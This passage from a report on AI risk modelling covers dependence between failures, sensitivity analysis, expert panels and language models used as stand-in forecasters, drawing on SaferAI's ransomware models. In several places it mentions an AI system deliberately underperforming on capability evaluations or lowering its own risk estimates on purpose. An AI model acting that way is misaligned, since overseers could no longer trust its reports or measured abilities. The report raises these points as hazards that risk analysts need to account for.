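This requires one correlation per pair of parameters, or a single correlation if the modeller assumes all pairs are alike. The modeller must also choose the type of copula, which Touzet and colleagues mention as a difficulty. The choice matters most for extreme values. Suppose two parameters have a correlation of 0.5 and one of them is in the top 1% of its distribution. Under a normal copula, the other has a 13% chance of being in its top 1% too. Under a Student t copula with four degrees of freedom, which links extreme values more closely, the chance is 29%. Experts can hardly be expected to know which copula is right, and the two differ little for ordinary values.

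Pairwise correlations also don't fully determine the probability that three or more events occur together. With the beta factor of 10%, any two of the three safeguards fail together about 1.8% of the time. But other patterns of failure with the same pairwise probabilities can put the chance that all three fail anywhere from 0% to 1.8%. The choice of copula determines that chance, usually without anyone having judged it.

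Non-parametric Bayesian networks use copulas inside a graph. In *Distribution-Free Continuous Bayesian Belief Nets*, Kurowicka and Cooke let each variable have any continuous distribution and attach a rank correlation to each arrow. A rank correlation measures how closely two variables' percentiles move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. They illustrate the method with a model of flight crew alertness.

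For the earlier example of oversight quality, the network would need three numbers for the arrows:

- the rank correlation between coverage and quality
- the rank correlation between skill and quality, for a given level of coverage
- the rank correlation between speed and quality, for given levels of coverage and skill

Making the later correlations conditional prevents contradictions. With ordinary correlations, an expert could say that A and C each have a correlation of 0.9 with B but zero correlation with each other, which is impossible. Conditional rank correlations can take any values between −1 and 1 without contradicting one another.

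Three correlations are far fewer than the full table's 500 parameters. Each variable also needs its own distribution, but an organisation's records can supply this for any variable it already measures. For those variables, experts have to judge only the correlations.

Experts don't have to state a correlation directly. A modeller can ask, "If coverage is above its median, how likely is it that quality is also above its median?" An answer of one half means no correlation. Under a normal copula, an answer of two thirds corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48. Questions about the second and third arrows are harder because they come with conditions. Researchers working on aviation networks argued that experts do better when they compare the strengths of two influences, for example by saying that skill matters half as much as coverage.

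The aviation work led to the Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009), which came out of debate over the risks of air traffic around Schiphol airport. The model combines event sequences, fault trees and Bayesian networks. An earlier Dutch demonstration project had chosen Bayesian networks because AND and OR gates could not capture human and organisational behaviour well. Such networks can have hundreds of variables, far too many to handle with full conditional probability tables.

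The software for the Dutch model used the normal copula, which imposes a restriction that ranked nodes also have. Once every variable is on a normal scale, a given change in one parent shifts the child by the same amount regardless of the other parents' values. The network therefore can't represent a cause that matters only when another is present, such as the lost instructions that did no harm until the agents also had an unsafe tool. For AI, the method suits gradual quantities like staff workload or the quality of oversight better than combinations of yes/no failures.

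| Approach | Numbers for 5 yes/no events | Numbers for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5 | 10 |
| Beta factor, with equal probabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Copula with one shared correlation | 6 | 11 |
| Common yes/no parent | 11 | 21 |
| Copula with a correlation for each pair | 15 | 55 |
| Full list of combinations | 31 | 1,023 |

### Dependence in SaferAI's models

SaferAI's method lets the modeller add a common parent for any shared cause they can name, such as an attacker's skill. Murray and colleagues mention copulas for other cases but leave them out for simplicity.

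In the cyber models, the most important common parent is the AI system's score on a benchmark. Experts estimate each factor for five levels of capability, and the modeller then sets the score to a known value. This avoids the mistake in the five-step example, because the calculation never averages the estimates for strong and weak AI before multiplying. But it requires many estimates. Murray and colleagues needed 50 from each expert for the ransomware model alone, each with a range and a rationale. To reduce the work, they did not ask about factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI.

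Even when the score is fixed, what that score means for real attacks remains uncertain. SaferAI accounts for part of this uncertainty by using a single expert's answers in each pass of the simulation. Suppose one expert thinks an AI with a given score would succeed at each of five steps 80% of the time, and another thinks 20%. Drawing from one expert at a time gives an average success rate of 16% for the whole attack, while averaging the two experts at each step first would give 3%, by the same arithmetic as for strong and weak AI models.

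The procedure handles one expert's own uncertainty less well. If an expert is unsure whether the AI would help at every step or at none, the simulation draws each step separately from that expert's ranges. This loses the connection between the steps and brings the average back toward 3%. The procedure also cannot correct an error that all the experts share, and simulated experts may share errors if they run on the same language model.

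Murray and colleagues acknowledge two other omissions in their method paper. One is the connection between the number of attackers and their chance of success, since more people will probably attempt an attack that is more likely to work. In an invented example, strong AI leads to 20 attempts with a 16% chance of success each, and weak AI to 10 with a 4% chance each. If strong and weak AI are equally likely, the expected number of successes is 1.8, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance gives 1.5.

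The other omission could have a much larger effect. All the models rely on evaluations that may miss some of an AI system's abilities, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. Such a failure would make the estimates for every scenario too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect its probability to dominate every other parameter if the models included it. If there is a 20% chance that the evaluations missed something important, and the true harm would then be three times the estimate, expected harm rises by 40% in all nine scenarios. A common parent can represent this with only those two numbers.

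### Whether correlations are worth modelling

In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues are sceptical about adding more dependence to the models. They accept that AI capabilities tend to rise together, but warn that modelling this may require new parameters too uncertain to be worth adding. They see the difficulty of modelling dependence well as a reason to keep models small.

If experts can say only that beta is between 1% and 30%, the chance that all three safeguards fail is between 0.2% and 3%. Assuming independence sets beta to zero and gives 0.1%, which is below that entire range. Leaving beta out hides the uncertainty without reducing it. The formula is almost linear in beta at these values, so an analyst who needs only the expected risk can use experts' average beta.

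The five attack steps give a similar result. If nobody knows how far apart strong and weak AI models are, the success rates for each step might be anywhere from 60% for strong models and 40% for weak ones to 90% and 10%. The attack then succeeds between 4% and 30% of the time, so the 3% estimate, which assumes the steps are independent, is again too low across the whole range.

The workshop's argument is much stronger against eliciting every correlation separately. Suppose a normal copula uses one correlation for all ten pairs of steps, chosen to match how often two steps succeed together. It gives the whole attack about an 18% chance of success, compared with the correct 16%. A separate correlation for each pair would not have improved this estimate, because all the pairs in the example are alike. Experts who had to judge ten correlations would probably add more noise than information.

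A carelessly chosen beta can also mislead. If the true beta is 2%, as for the reactor pumps, all three safeguards fail together about 0.3% of the time. Assuming independence gives 0.1%, about a third of the true rate, while a default beta of 10% gives nearly four times the true rate. It is therefore worth checking first whether dependence could change the decision. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time, so all three cannot fail together more often than that, however strong the dependence. If a company would make the same choice at 0.1% and at 10%, it does not need to ask experts about beta.

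## Choosing which probabilities to elicit and how precisely

As with beta, a number in a model is worth experts' time only if it could change the decision. Modellers therefore often work in two stages. They first fill all the tables with rough values and calculate how much the answer depends on each one. They then use the experts' remaining time to refine the values that affect the answer most, with a formal panel if necessary. The oncologists' quick estimates for the cancer network were the first stage of such a plan.

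### How far one number moves the answer

Suppose a monitor raises an alert about an AI system, and the operator wants to know how likely it is that the system has a misaligned goal. The network has a single arrow, from the goal to the alert, and three parameters. With invented rough values, 1% of systems have a misaligned goal, the monitor raises an alert for 80% of those, and it raises a false alert for 5% of the others. The probability of a misaligned goal after an alert is then 13.9%. If the false-alert rate is $x$ instead of 5%, the probability is

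$$f(x) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99x} = \frac{0.008}{0.008 + 0.99x}.$$

This is a sensitivity function, which gives the answer in terms of one parameter while the others stay fixed. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, a paper from 2000, give a proof that it always has the form

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha x + \beta}{\gamma x + \delta}.$$

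The numerator is the probability of both the outcome and the evidence (here, the alert), and the denominator is the probability of the evidence alone. Each is a sum of products in which $x$ appears at most once, so each is a straight line in $x$. If a row has more than two outcomes, the other probabilities change in proportion so the row still adds to one. A forecast that uses no evidence has a denominator of 1, so the function is a straight line.

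Suppose the operator shuts a system down if the probability of a misaligned goal is at least 10%. Varying each parameter over a plausible range gives:

| Parameter | Rough value | Plausible range | Probability after an alert | Decision changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with a misaligned goal | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | 1.6% to 45.7% | 0.69% |
| Alerts for misaligned systems | 80% | 60% to 95% | 10.8% to 16.1% | 55% |
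| False alerts for other systems | 5% | 4% to 6% | 16.8% to 11.9% | 7.3% |

Only the first parameter can change the decision within its range, so experts should spend their time on that one. The false-alert rate also has a strong effect, but the operator can measure it on ordinary systems, which keeps its range narrow.

Analysts often summarise the function by its slope at the rough value. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) warns that the slope may not be enough for larger changes. In the example, if the false-alert rate is lowered from 5% to 1%, using the slope gives an answer of about 23%, but the function gives 45%.

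Testing every parameter by trial and error can take thousands of runs. Kjærulff and van der Gaag's method finds the functions relating each parameter to the model's output in three passes through the network, so computing time is rarely an obstacle when only one parameter varies at a time.

Some researchers have doubted that the second stage is necessary. Experiments published in 1996 suggested that Bayesian networks tolerate inaccurate parameters well. Kjærulff and van der Gaag object that these experiments averaged the probability of the correct diagnosis over many cases, and an average can stay the same while the probabilities in individual cases change. They also cite a 1999 study with real patient data that found high sensitivity to parameter values. A modeller therefore has to test whether rough values are good enough for a particular question.

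### Whether a better number is worth its cost

Value of information measures how much a decision would improve, on average, if the decision-maker learned an unknown quantity first. If $U(a, \theta)$ is the result of action $a$ when the unknown quantity is $\theta$, the value of learning $\theta$ exactly is

$$E\big[\max_a U(a, \theta)\big] - \max_a E\big[U(a, \theta)\big].$$

Suppose a company can pay $1 million for a safeguard that would prevent a $50 million incident, and it considers incident probabilities of 1% and 5% equally likely. The expected loss without the safeguard is 3% of $50 million, or $1.5 million, so the company buys it. If the company knew the true probability, it would buy the safeguard only at 5% and accept an expected loss of $0.5 million at 1%. Its average cost would fall from $1 million to $0.75 million, so an expert panel's estimate of the probability is worth at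 most $250,000. A panel that costs more than that would lose the company money, and one that only narrows the range is worth less than $250,000.

If the two possible probabilities were 3% and 30%, the company would buy the safeguard either way. The information would then be worth nothing, even though the uncertainty is greater.

In their method paper, Murray and colleagues recommend choosing further work on AI risk by its value of information. They suggest finding the parameter whose uncertainty contributes most to the upper end of the risk estimate, and the disagreement between experts that most affects the result. They expect quantities such as the number of attackers to deserve attention first, because quantities have no upper limit. For their cyber models, they calculated how much the distribution of total harm would change if one factor became known. All four factors contributed about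 equally to the uncertainty, so the calculation did not identify a clear priority.

### Numbers that matter only together

Testing one parameter at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, give an example in which two medical tests are the parents of a disease. The slopes for the two tests' probabilities of being positive are only 0.015 and 0.060, so raising either probability by ten percentage points barely changes the probability of disease, but raising both increases it steeply.

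The same thing would happen with AI agents that lose control only when they have both lost their instructions and gained an unsafe tool. Suppose the two conditions are independent, each has a roughly estimated probability of 5%, and together they lead to loss of control 60% of the time. The overall risk is then 0.15%. It rises to 1.5% if one condition's probability is really 50%, and to 15% if both probabilities are.

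Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli recommend Sobol indices, which treat all the parameters as uncertain at once. Each parameter has two:

- The variance component is the share of the answer's variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned this parameter's true value.
- The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the modeller learned every parameter except this one.

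If the answer is the product of two probabilities that could each be anywhere from 0 to 1, each probability accounts for 3/7 of the variance on its own and 4/7 when their interaction is included. The second figure is its total index. A parameter with a small total index can keep its rough value. But the method needs a range for every parameter and treats their errors as independent.

### How much of an error can pass through a table

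These calculations need a complete set of rough values. Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, propose a check that needs fewer. They define a table's *diameter* as the largest total variation distance between any two of its rows. For a yes/no child, this is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of "yes". If the table for $Y$ given $X$ is correct but the distribution of $X$ is wrong, then

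$$\text{error in } Y \le \text{diameter of } Y\text{'s table} \times \text{error in } X,$$

where both errors are total variation distances. A diameter cannot exceed 1, so an error never grows as it passes through a table.

Leonelli and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook network of lung disease. Smoking affects lung cancer, an OR gate combines cancer with tuberculosis, and the result affects a chest X-ray. The conditional probability tables for these three steps have diameters of 0.09, 1 and 0.93, which multiply to 0.084. So if the assumed share of smokers is wrong by 20 percentage points, the probability of an abnormal X-ray is wrong by at most 1.7 points.

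A modeller can estimate the diameter before filling in the whole table by asking experts for only the best and worst rows. For the loss-of-control table, this takes two answers instead of 48. If the two rows are nearly the same, the other 46 need little effort, and so do any earlier tables that affect the model's result only through this one.

The same measure can show which levels of a variable to merge. In a network about innovation at Italian companies, merging regional and national markets reduced one table's diameter from 0.344 to 0.111, so the distinction between them mattered. Merging two of the three levels for the share of employees with degrees did not change another table's diameter, which stayed at 0.941.

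Leonelli and colleagues also used the strengths of the arrows to rank the variables by their influence on company revenue. This ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from the full network. Rankings based on the graph's shape alone had correlations between −0.80 and 0.66, depending on a setting with no obvious right value. The shape of a graph is therefore a poor guide to which numbers matter. However, the arrow strengths in this test came from finished tables rather than from experts.

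For rare harms, the bound can make a serious error look negligible, as total variation distance can. Suppose the incident probabilities in a table run from 0.001% to 1%. The diameter is about 0.01, so an error of 20 percentage points in an earlier probability changes the estimated risk by at most 0.2 points. If that estimate is 0.05%, the true risk could be as high as 0.25%, which is five times the estimate. The modeller should therefore compare the bound with the estimated risk.

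### SaferAI's 85% cut-off

SaferAI's much simpler rule is to skip steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues used this rule to leave out four steps: mapping the network and copying the data out (both 85%), and collecting data and keeping remote control (both 90%). As a result, each expert made 20 fewer estimates.

The rule is safe for a single step in a chain, because AI can raise a probability of 85% to at most 100%, which multiplies the attack's chance of success by 1.18. But these increases multiply across skipped steps. The four skipped steps have a joint probability of 58.5%, so an AI that made all of them certain would raise the attack's chance of success by a factor of 1.7. Even halving each step's failure rate would raise it by a factor of 1.3.

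The five attack steps that the experts did assess had more room to improve, up to a factor of nine. But the simulated experts' most likely values for these steps with the best AI of October 2025 multiply to only about 1.6 times the baseline. The possible effect of the skipped steps is therefore as large as the estimated effect of the five assessed steps.

A safer rule would apply the cut-off to the product of the skipped steps' probabilities. In the ransomware model, the modeller could then skip only one of the four steps, because even the two 90% steps have a joint probability of 81%.

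The cut-off also works only for increases in a step's probability of success. A step that succeeds 85% of the time can still become much less likely to succeed, so a model for comparing safeguards needs an estimate for it. For example, a filter that reduced the success rate of copying data out from 85% to 17% would cut successful attacks by a factor of five. A modeller should not apply the cut-off to the reliability of safeguards either, because raising a safeguard's reliability from 85% to 95% reduces its failures from 15% to 5%, a factor of three.

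### Bands, intervals and signs

Experts can also save time by giving less precise answers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) sorts likelihoods into bands that each cover a factor of ten. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on. A table combines the likelihood band with one of six severity levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

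The bands come with everyday comparisons, but some are in the wrong band. Rolling two sixes with two dice three times in a row has a probability of about 1 in 47,000, but it is used as an example for the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Wide bands make small errors harmless, but people can still misjudge rare events by more than one band.

Multiplying bands also loses precision quickly. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the framework multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it and that harm follows. If each is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Even if the three errors are independent and every position within a band is equally likely on a log scale, the middle 90% of products covers a factor of about 46. Bands are therefore better for sorting risks into broad groups than for checking them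 against a limit.

Experts can instead give an interval for each probability. A credal network is a Bayesian network whose tables contain sets of possible distributions, such as those defined by intervals. It gives the lowest and highest answers that any allowed combination of these distributions could produce. The pyAgrum software library's tutorial *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian networks using credal networks* recommends credal networks as a fairly efficient way to test a Bayesian network. Murray and colleagues say such methods represent uncertain beliefs cleanly but can require a lot of computation.

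The intervals can become too wide to use even in a short chain. Suppose every step succeeds between 50% and 70% of the time, and a company has to act if the whole chain has more than a 10% chance of success:

| Steps | With 60% per step | Lowest and highest | Above the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% to 70% | yes |
| 2 | 36% | 25% to 49% | yes |
| 3 | 21.6% | 12.5% to 34.3% | yes |
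| 4 | 13.0% | 6.3% to 24.0% | unclear |
| 5 | 7.8% | 3.1% to 16.8% | unclear |

With five steps, the highest answer is more than five times the lowest. A simulation that draws each probability evenly and independently from its interval would give a narrower 90% range of about 5% to 11%, but this relies on errors in different steps cancelling out. If optimism biases every estimate in the same direction, the true answer could be near either end of the wider interval, depending on whose success the expert hoped for.

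The easiest question for an expert is whether a parent raises or lowers the risk. In 1990 the computer scientist Michael Wellman introduced qualitative probabilistic networks, which have a sign on each arrow instead of probabilities. A plus means that a higher value of the parent makes higher values of the child more likely, and a minus means it makes them less likely, whatever the other parents' states. Signs multiply along a path, so a plus followed by a minus gives a minus. If two paths have opposite signs, the direction of the overall effect is unknown.

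This happens even in the three-variable network from the first section. Capability raises the risk of an incident directly, but it also makes monitoring more likely, which lowers the risk. The signs of the two effects don't determine which is larger. With that example's numbers, highly capable systems have an incident rate of 2.2%, compared with 0.19% for the others, so the direct effect is much larger.

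Signs are more useful for checking a table than for replacing it. Checking against them would have revealed the error in the telecoms engineers' table, where a better testing process made testing less effective. A modeller can ask for the signs first and then look for any row of the finished table that contradicts them.

### Rough values and missing causes

Screening can fail if the rough values are wrong. In the AI agent example, the effect of a change in the probability of lost instructions is proportional to the probability of an unsafe tool. If the rough value for the tool is 0.1%, the probability of lost instructions seems hardly worth asking experts about. If operators later give unsafe tools to half of their agents, the same error in the probability of lost instructions matters 500 times as much. The modeller should repeat the screening with pessimistic values as well as best guesses,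 and again after experts have revised the important numbers. Leonelli and colleagues likewise recommend a sensitivity analysis once elicitation is complete.

Collecting additional rough values does not help if the graph is wrong. A sensitivity analysis can vary only the parameters in the graph, so it cannot show the effect of an omitted cause or arrow. For example, if the graph has no arrow from capability to monitoring, changing the capability estimate will never change the model's estimate of how often monitoring fails.

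Varying a leak probability shows how much unlisted causes could matter in total, but does not identify them. To look for them, the modeller can ask people who did not draw the graph to describe how an incident might happen, then check whether the graph contains a path for each account. This check should come before the screening, because experts may otherwise spend hours refining a probability in a graph that omits the most likely route to harm.

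## Expert panels and language models as sources of probabilities

Even after a modeller shortens the list of questions, someone has to answer those that remain. A panel that follows a set procedure usually does this better than one person, and researchers have recently begun to use language models in place of human experts. Panels improve the estimates and language models make them cheaper, but neither reduces how many the causal model needs. Drury and colleagues make this point about panel procedures, which they describe as costly even for a small number of probabilities.

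### Three panel procedures

Most panel procedures descend from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a conversation:

1. Each expert studies the evidence alone and makes a private estimate.
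2. The group discusses the estimates and the reasons for them, which often shows that people have understood the question differently.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. Letting them choose their own confidence level tends to make them less overconfident. The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 30% and they are 60% sure that the true value lies between 20% and 50%, a common way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 15% to 60%.

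Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 by asking 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages almost always beat individuals, and the second estimates were better than the first.

The Sheffield framework (SHELF) aims for a distribution that the whole group accepts. Experts first write down private judgments, such as a median and quartiles. The facilitator displays these, leads a discussion of the differences, and asks the group what an impartial observer who had heard the discussion would believe. The facilitator then fits a curve to the answer and points out its implications, such as the chance of exceeding some high value. The group adjusts the curve until everyone is satisfied. The discussion can bring out evidence that averaging the private judgments would miss, but it can also favour whoever argues most forcefully.

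Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their results on a test:

1. The analyst collects calibration questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts do not.
2. For these and for the real questions, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.
3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy. If the percentiles are right, about 5% of the true answers fall below the expert's range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it.
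4. The analyst also scores how informative the expert is, with narrower ranges scoring higher.
5. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy is below a chosen minimum. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

With $n$ questions, expected shares $p_i$ and observed shares $s_i$, the accuracy score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least as large as

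$$2n \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose that, on 20 questions, two true answers fall below an expert's ranges, two fall above them and eight fall in each middle part. That expert scores 0.62. A second expert, with four below, four above and six in each middle part, scores 0.006. Even if the second expert's ranges are twice as informative, the first expert gets about 50 times the second's weight.

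Few experts do well on this test. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies with 320 experts and found that about 70% scored below 0.05, usually a sign of overconfidence. They also tested the weights on calibration questions that had not been used to set them, and performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. Performance weights scored higher because they gave narrower ranges, but their statistical accuracy was somewhat lower. Equal weights may therefore be the safer choice for a model of catastrophe, where a range that is too narrow can exclude the worst outcomes.

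### How well experts predict the effects of AI

Cooke's method needs calibration questions that resemble the real ones, and experiments on AI uplift can provide them. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. They included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. These are the median predictions:

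| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts. This is weak evidence for replacing specialists with forecasters, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The results are better evidence that members of a panel can err in the same direction, since all three groups expected the language models to help much more than they did.

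The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% among all respondents and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. Giving more weight to good predictors would therefore have lowered the estimate, but only slightly compared with the spread of answers, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%. The ranking of predictors is also less informative than its 12 questions suggest, because anyone who expected novices to struggle would have done well on many of them.

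### SaferAI's questions and what they cost

SaferAI used IDEA for its ransomware model. For each parameter, Murray and colleagues chose about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They asked experts to estimate the parameter's value if a given task were the hardest one that the attackers' AI could solve more than nine times in ten. The experts also received base rates and accounts of past attacks, and superforecasters questioned their reasoning during the discussion.

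Recruiting experts is difficult. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply the model's 50 estimates in two rounds. According to the method paper, one causal model can require up to a month of part-time work. The study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, or $200 for each of the 50 numbers. If cost is proportional to the number of estimates, the full loss-of-control table would cost $9,600, compared with $1,400 for the seven numbers of a noisy-AND.

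Other panels have taken longer. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, cite a typical time of three to four months for a three-round Delphi study. They also mention a US assessment of five nuclear plants that involved several hundred experts over several years.

The answers to SaferAI's questions contained some plain mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every capability level. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so a wide range from one expert may mean much less than the same range from another.

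The team also tested the review of the baseline estimates, which a specialist carried out before the panel met. It secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities given to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that expert review catches large errors in cybersecurity, where practitioners know roughly how often each step works. A reviewer of a loss-of-control model would have no such experience.

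### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine scenarios, so it used a language model for most of them. According to the method paper, SaferAI first prompts the model to analyse a benchmark task and work out what else an AI that could solve it would be able to do. A second prompt provides this analysis and requests a plausible range, a check for over- or underconfidence, a comparison with real-world experience, and finally an estimate with reasons.

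The team repeated this with five personas, which are descriptions of imaginary experts. One persona leads a red team, a group that firms hire to attack their own systems. He or she stresses stealth and knows what works in practice. The final estimate is the simple average of the five answers. A second round made little difference, so the cyber models use only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

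One test of the procedure was to estimate the same uplift from two benchmarks that measure similar skills. The two estimates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows consistency, but both estimates could still be 20 points too high.

In another test, the trend in the language model's estimates closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. The importance of this match depends on how far apart the groups are, because an estimator that matches one of two widely separated groups must be far from the other. Human panels can disagree widely. In a pilot study reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), two panels estimated how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with AI at five levels of capability. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage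 points.

The most direct comparison used the ransomware model, for which both the nine experts and the language model had given estimates. For probabilities, the language model's answers were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, its answers were up to 70% lower. Since the ransomware model multiplies actors, attempts and damage, halving all three would cut the estimated harm to an eighth.

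The language model's estimates also sometimes fell as the AI became more capable, even though the prompt states that an AI able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have depended on how relevant the named task was to the attack step. A modeller can catch such errors by checking that each parameter moves in the expected direction from one capability level to the next.

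### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested estimates on questions with known answers. They gave panels of five personas the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with one score hidden, and asked them to estimate it. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores.

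This is a good result, but the problem was easier than most in risk modelling because the panel could see how similar agents had done. Nobody has a list of measured success rates for ransomware gangs with different AI systems. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the agents' names, the correlation on two of the benchmarks became negative. The estimates therefore depended heavily on what the language models already knew about particular AI systems, so they may be much worse for a hypothetical future system. On one benchmark, the largest deviation occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen.

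The ranges were less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated. A simulation that draws values from such ranges will probably understate the uncertainty in the total.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, including SaferAI's ransomware study. As in SaferAI's own test, the language models came close to the experts on probabilities and diverged on counts. The models also gave surprisingly low figures for the ransom. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give an average of $550,000. The question was about the average among those who pay, but four of the five personas in each panel had started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates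 were within 6% of the human median at every capability level.

Human panels misread questions too, but repeating a study with them is expensive. A modeller using language models can reword a question or add new evidence and run it again the same day. In the third study, on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, adding observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%. The new estimates may still be wrong. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models gave a median rise of about 65 mm, while the human experts gave 120 mm.

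Researchers have also used language models to fill in Bayesian networks directly. In 2025, Nafar and colleagues did this for 80 published networks, from healthcare to finance, and the results were closer to the published tables than random or uniform probabilities. Those baselines are easy to beat, and the language models may have seen some of the networks in training. Others have used language models to supply starting distributions that data can later correct, and Jackson and colleagues summarise two such studies. Capstick and colleagues produced these distributions automatically for simple predictive models, in tasks such as clinical classification. Selby and colleagues found that the distributions can be informative but favour well-documented settings and vary from one language model to another. AI catastrophes are very poorly documented, and there may never be enough data to correct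 a bad starting distribution.

### Five personas, one language model

Five personas look like a panel, but they share the same training data. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much estimates in the ransomware study changed with the persona and with the underlying language model:

| Comparison | Difference in first round | Difference after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same language model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
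| Same persona, different language models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The personas almost agree once they have read a summary of each other's reasons, but the choice of language model still shifts the answer by more than four points. An analyst might mistake this agreement for a consensus. In the malware study, replacing the security experts with five identical superforecasters changed the average estimates by only two to three points. By the earlier formula for correlated experts, if the errors of five personas have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as good as that of 1.2 independent experts.

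Using several language models from different developers is therefore better than adding personas to one. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the disagreement between language models, because the spread of the final answers is too narrow. This method still misses errors that all the language models share, perhaps because they learned from the same reports and forum posts.

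Jackson and colleagues also describe a problem they call epistemic circularity, which arises because the estimator comes from the same kind of technology as the system being assessed. If developers and their AI systems both overlook a dangerous ability, an estimator built on a similar system will probably overlook it too. A misaligned system could also lower its estimates on purpose, just as it might underperform on a capability test. The problem matters more for misalignment and loss of control than for ransomware, where an outside analyst can check at least some of the estimates against incident records.

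Policymakers may also trust human judgment more than language models, even where the models predict equally well. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the two under human oversight. For example, language models could supply the rough values for screening, while a human panel estimates the few numbers that could change a decision. The low price of extra model answers does not justify returning to a full 48-row table, because a person still has to check the rows.

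### Asking about the parts or about the total

All of this assumes that a modeller should ask about parts of the risk rather than the whole. In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, a critic argued that it would be more accurate to describe an AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask how much annual damage they expect. Experts answering this question can allow for things that SaferAI's causal models leave out, such as a surge in attacks once they become very profitable, or firms improving their defences as losses mount. The critic thought that any one of these could change the total more than careful estimation of the individual steps would.

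Krys, a SaferAI researcher, replied that experts in the workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and that panels had agreed on them more readily. An estimate of the total risk also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it is little help in deciding which step to defend. The critic objected that if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the modeller has decided that for them.

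Suppose two experts agree that AI would double successful attacks from 128 to 256 a year if defences stayed the same. One expects firms to respond and prevent half of the increase, which would leave 192. A model with fixed defences gives 256 for both experts, so its results don't show that they disagree.

Broad and narrow questions can also both hide differences in what experts imagine. Krys worries that a broad question leads each expert to picture a different scenario. SaferAI's method paper acknowledges that with narrow questions, experts may picture different ways of carrying out each step, so the combined estimate may not describe a coherent attack. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on doubted that current data justify very detailed models, because the detail can suggest more accuracy than the inputs have.

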